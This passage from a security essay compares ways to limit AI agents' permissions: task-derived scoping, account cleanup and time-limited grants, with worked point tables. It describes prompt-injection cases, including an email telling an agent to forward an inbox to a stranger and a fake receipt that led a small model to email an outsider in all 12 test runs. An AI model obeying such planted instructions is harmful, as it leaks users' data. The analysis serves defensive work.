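Sometimes nobody can know at the start which permissions a task will need. Shi and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The agent opens the email and learns that it has to summarise recent emails and post the summary to Slack. One of those recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, so the agent learns about both the legitimate job and the attack by reading emails.

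Conseca's policy model never receives the emails, so the attack can't influence it, but it can't account for the to-do list either. Tsai and Bagdasarian call this a basic limitation. PAuth would prompt the user about actions it couldn't derive from the request. Progent proposes adding the permissions for the to-do list and waits for approval.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises this approach because Progent's revisions still depend on a language model to filter out malicious instructions. The solver partly addresses this problem, because it detects any attempt to add access even if an attacker has fooled the model, but someone still has to recognise the request as malicious and refuse it. A company can set Progent to refuse all additions automatically, which is safer but would stop the agent from finishing Alice's list.

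Only 6% of revisions in the AgentDojo tests were requests for more access. If every tool call led to a revision, a task with 20 calls would produce about one request for approval.

Checking actions one at a time can also miss harm that builds up. Tsai and Bagdasarian observe that sending one email may be harmless while flooding someone's inbox is not. They suggest policies that cover a sequence of actions, but these are harder to write because an agent can reach the same result in many ways.

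### Trying it before enforcing it

Deriving permissions from the task is most useful for a general assistant, since a fixed scope already suits an agent with one job.

Noyan distinguishes between enforcing the classifier's decisions and only recording them. A company could start by recording them for a few weeks while its agents keep their existing access. When an agent uses a permission that the classifier would have withheld, someone who knows the work should check whether the task required it, since agents sometimes use more powerful tools than they need. These checks would give the company an under-grant rate for its own tasks. It could then enforce the decisions first for permissions to delete or export, if few legitimate tasks would lose them.

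The company should also test the classifier on a department whose tasks it hasn't seen. Noyan trained and tested it on the same six departments, so it may have learned which permissions each department usually needs instead of how to infer them from the task. Testing it on poisoned tasks would show how easily an attacker can obtain extra permissions. Surapani and colleagues also recommend measuring wrongly denied actions and the burden on users, because people have a reason to switch off a system that keeps interrupting them.

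## Comparing the remedies on one worked case

The account manager's agent inherits 150 points of authority from her account. She used 27 of them in 90 days, and drafting a reply takes 4. Applying each remedy to these numbers gives a rough idea of what a compromised agent could still do.

### Points left after each remedy

| Remedy | Points left | Cut | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 0% | The agent signs in as the account manager |
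| One typical access review | 148 | 1% | Her manager revokes 1.2% of her permissions, of average severity |
| Role ceiling | 108 | 28% | Noyan's 27.9% reduction applies to her account |
| Automatic trimming to logged use | 36 | 76% | Amazon's policy tool does as well on her account as on the 11 roles in its test |
| Perfect cleanup to recorded use | 27 | 82% | She needs nothing that she didn't use in those 90 days |
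| Role ceiling and classifier | 23 | 84% | Noyan's 84.4% reduction applies to her account |
| Perfect task scope | 4 | 97% | The agent gets exactly what the reply needs |

A fixed scope for an agent that only drafts replies also leaves 4 points, but a just-in-time grant of her whole account leaves all 150 for as long as the grant lasts.

The order is certain only for the two perfect remedies. The permissions that a reply needs are among those she used, so perfect task scoping beats perfect cleanup whatever the severity weights. Real systems make mistakes, and there are at least three ways to apply Noyan's results to her account:

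- As a share of everything the agent held, the 84.4% reduction leaves 23 points. But that agent started with every permission in the company, while hers starts with one employee's.
- Measured from the role ceiling, which resembles her account more closely, the classifier removed 78.3%. That would leave 33 points, more than perfect cleanup does.
- The classifier wrongly granted about 2% of the points that tasks didn't need. At that rate, her agent would have its 4 points and about 3 of the other 146, for a total of 7.

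The third estimate is much lower because the average task in that test needed about 15% of all the points, while the reply needs less than 3%. The estimate is probably optimistic, since telling 100 permissions apart is harder than telling 15 apart.

The estimates for cleanup vary even more. Four typical quarterly reviews would leave 143 points. If her manager did as well as the students in Baumer and colleagues' experiment, who caught 76% of the excess permissions, a single review would leave 57. That assumes everything she didn't use is excess, but 90 days of logs can miss work she does once a year. If the specialists' estimate of 22.8% excess applied to her account, even a perfect review would leave about 116 points.

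Based on measured results for both kinds of remedy, the classifier leaves 7 to 33 points, automatic trimming leaves 36, and a year of ordinary reviews leaves 143. The classifier does much better than ordinary reviews, but its advantage over automatic trimming is too small to rely on, especially as Amazon's tool worked on roles with fairly repetitive tasks.

### What could reverse the order

Counting the records within reach can reverse the ranking of the remedies. After perfect cleanup, an agent that signs in as the account manager has 27 points over her 40 customers, for an upper bound of 1,080. A task-scoped agent has only 4 points, but with access to every customer, its upper bound is 20,000. Task scoping is therefore much worse here unless the agent is also limited to its user's customers.

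People may also work around a system that blocks them. Suppose the scoping system usually grants exactly the right 4 points, but when it withholds a permission the agent needs, the account manager lets the agent use her own account. Noyan's full system denied a needed permission in 23% of tasks. If she used the workaround in 23% of tasks, the agent would hold 38 points on average. Perfect cleanup does better if she uses it in more than about 16% of tasks.

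An agent with too little access may keep working without the information it needs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a company's account of a year of using agents internally, in which overly narrow permissions left agents working from incomplete information. A reply agent that can't see a customer's last three complaints, for example, might draft a bad reply instead of stopping. The guide suggests letting an agent read all the evidence and propose a change, which a separate identity with narrower write access then carries out. This keeps the agent informed, but an attacker who compromises it could use its wide read access to steal data.

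Finally, a task may not have a single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for programs that use their services. For about 30% to 33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to email, files and other Microsoft data, more than one minimal set would work. The figure for Google was 3.2%. The alternatives always allowed different operations, and a simple severity scale often failed to separate them. Microsoft's scale gives the same level to a grant that reaches 11 operations and one that reaches 355. There could be a similar choice behind the account manager's 4 points, so whoever approves the scope should see the alternatives.

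### Counting time as well

To compare the remedies by authority-time, suppose the agent does one 20-minute job in an eight-hour working day.

| Permissions held | Points | Point-hours if held for eight hours | Point-hours if held for 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her whole account | 150 | 1,200 | 50 |
| Those she used in 90 days | 27 | 216 | 9 |
| Those the task needs | 4 | 32 | 1.3 |

Granting the agent her whole account for 20 minutes uses 50 point-hours of authority-time, against 216 for a cleaned-up account that stays active all day. The full-account grants use less only if the agent works for less than 86 minutes a day. In the original example it drafts replies for two hours, which raises their total to 300 point-hours, so the cleaned-up account uses less. If that account also stays active at night, its total rises to 648 and the short grants use less again. An organisation should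 therefore decide which hours to count before comparing a remedy that narrows access with one that shortens it.

Even a perfect task scope gives an agent some permissions before or after it needs them. *CreepScope* measured this in 12 invented workflows of four to seven steps, counting one unit for each unnecessary permission the agent held at each step. Full access averaged 117 units. Granting all of the task's permissions at the start reduced this to 26, and granting each one when first needed, without withdrawing any, reduced it to 13. Withdrawing each permission after its step reduced it to zero, but only because the simulator had each step's requirements in advance.

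The reply agent's steps are reading the message, reading the customer's record and saving the draft. By the same count, granting all three permissions at the start gives 6 units, and granting them one at a time without withdrawing any gives 3.

A small test with a real model showed why withdrawing a permission can matter. After an agent had sent an approved email, it received a fake delivery receipt containing an instruction to send another to an outsider. The model tried to send the second email in all 12 runs. It succeeded in the nine where it still had permission to send and failed in the three where the system had withdrawn that permission. The test covered only one workflow and one old, small model, Qwen2 7B.

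### The limit of cleanup

An employee's account has to cover every task she does, because nobody changes it between tasks. Let N(t) be the set of permissions that task t needs, and let w be the total severity weight of a set. If neither remedy blocks any work, then:

points after cleanup ≥ w(N(1) ∪ N(2) ∪ … ∪ N(k))

points after task scoping ≥ w(N(t)), where t is the current task

The symbol ∪ means the lists are combined. The combined list contains the current task's list, so the lower limit for cleanup is never below the one for task scoping. The two limits are equal only when the current task needs everything that the job needs. Cleanup can therefore achieve as much as task scoping for a clerk who does the same thing all day, but the gap grows as the job becomes more varied.

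In Noyan's data, the invented company's role ceilings ranged from 16 points in the legal department to 26 in engineering and security, and they covered the needs of 595 of the 600 tasks. The average test task needed about a fifth of its department's ceiling. The ceilings may include permissions that no task needs, so the true gap could be smaller.

The same limit applies to a general assistant with a fixed scope. A company can get below it by removing rarely needed permissions from the account and granting them on request, but that is a step towards task scoping.

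### Evidence from comparisons

No published study appears to compare cleaning up employees' permissions with scoping their agents. Luo and colleagues compared two ways of building roles for agents, one based on what the agents used and the other on what their tasks needed. The researchers' own system, PRISM, uses the tool-removal experiments described earlier to group tasks with similar needs into roles.

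PRISM's roles had 9.9 tools on average, compared with 21.4 for standard role mining. Agents completed 78.2% of tasks with PRISM's roles and 64.2% with the standard ones, and an attacker could reach 15.9% of the high-risk tools instead of 58.6%. When the researchers replaced PRISM's experiments with counts of past use, completion fell to 69.5% and the attacker's reach rose to 31.2%. This is the fairer comparison because the rest of the system stayed the same, and choosing tools by need still did better than choosing them by past use on both measures.

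In 486 attacks with planted instructions, agents with PRISM's roles carried out a high-risk action 6.1% of the time, compared with 58.2% for agents with full access. Most of the remaining failures were in tasks that needed write permission. These results don't show that limiting agents' permissions works better than removing users' excess permissions, since all the records came from agents.

A company could run the missing comparison by testing four versions of an agent on the same tasks and attacks, one with an employee's existing access, one with that access cleaned up, one with a task scope, and one with both the cleanup and the task scope. *Ajar* (2026) offers two suitable scores. The first is the share of unneeded actions that a defence allows, weighted by harm and pooled across all tasks. The second is the share of required actions that it allows, calculated for each task and then averaged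 so that long tasks don't count more. Both scores are needed because a defence that blocks every action would do perfectly on the first while preventing all the required work.

### What only cleanup can do

Limiting an agent does not reduce the damage a thief can do with a stolen human account. A thief with the account manager's password has 150 points, however narrow her agent's scope is. Perfect cleanup of her permissions would reduce that to 27. Baumer and colleagues note that attackers target users with excessive permissions.

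Cleanup also limits what agents can do when the company doesn't know about them. An employee can connect an agent to her account without telling anyone, and the agent gets all her permissions. Cleaning up her account won't help if the agent finds a separate credential, as one did at PocketOS.

Finally, cleanup reduces the damage when agent scoping fails. If the account manager lets the agent use her own account for 23% of tasks, cleaning up that account first lowers the agent's average from 38 points to 9.

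### The remedies side by side

| Remedy | Cuts | Blocked work | Human effort | Takes effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact role mining | Neither | None | Analysts have to name and check the roles | After the company adopts the roles | Strong that it removes no access, because it reproduces every grant |
| Trimming to logged use | Breadth | Rare and annual work | Someone who knows the job checks each removal | After one to 13 months of logs | Moderate: real logs, but few accounts |
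| Access reviews | Breadth | Little at typical revocation rates; the students removed about 9 of 80 needed permissions | High, and repeated every cycle | When someone carries out the decision | Moderate: one company's records and one experiment |
| Fixed agent scope | Breadth | Little for a single job; 42% of tasks when Wu and colleagues removed actions from skills | One design per agent, then upkeep | When the agent stops using its old credentials | Moderate: systems enforced limits in tests, but there are no field trials |
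| Just-in-time grants | Time, and breadth if each grant is narrow | Tasks wait for approval | Low with rules, high with prompts | At once for new grants; withdrawal takes seconds to a day | Strong that less time means less exposure; weak that approvers catch attacks |
| Task-derived permissions | Breadth, and time if they end with the task | 21% to 23% of tasks in Noyan's test | Low per task, but someone has to handle refusals | After a few weeks of recording decisions | Limited: several simulations, none in a working company |

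### Where to start

An organisation with limited time should usually restrict its agents first, because it has fewer agents than employees and each change removes more authority. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can find whatever its user has permission to open, and Microsoft's deployment plan for it calls overly broad sharing one of the most common risks. Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* describes a way to restrict Copilot first, using a setting that hides chosen sites from it and from company-wide search while administrators correct the permissions.

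The setting is a stopgap because employees can still open the files, and Copilot can still find those they own or used recently. An update can take more than a week on a site with over 500,000 items, and hiding too many sites makes Copilot's answers less complete.

A reasonable order of work is:

1. List the agents and trace the accounts they use. Start with those that read text from strangers and can delete, export or send data. Replace their broad tokens with narrower ones and move backups out of their reach.
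2. Give each agent with a single job its own identity and a fixed scope, and limit it to its current user's records. For the account manager's agent, this lowers the upper bound on damage from 6,000 to 160. Microsoft recommends listing agents, replacing their broad roles, restricting their tools and setting up logs within 30 to 90 days, before deploying more of them.
3. Review the dangerous permissions that agents' users haven't exercised. The account manager has nine. The students took about eight seconds per decision, so at their pace it would take 21 hours to review nine permissions each for 1,000 employees, compared with 229 hours for 100 each. Real managers will probably need longer.
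4. Put an expiry date on new grants to employees, and close accounts that nobody uses.
5. Grant agents the remaining dangerous permissions only for a specific action and a short time. Have a person approve any action that the company can't undo.
6. Trim employees' other permissions, using at least 13 months of logs and asking someone who knows the work about each removal.
7. For general assistants, record what a task classifier would have allowed. Enforce its decisions on deletion and export first, once few legitimate tasks would fail.

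Steps 3 and 4 should come before step 2 if the agents can sign in only as their users, or if employees connect agents that the company can't find. In both cases, the employee's own permissions may be the only limit the company controls. The same order makes sense for a company that worries more about stolen passwords than about its agents.
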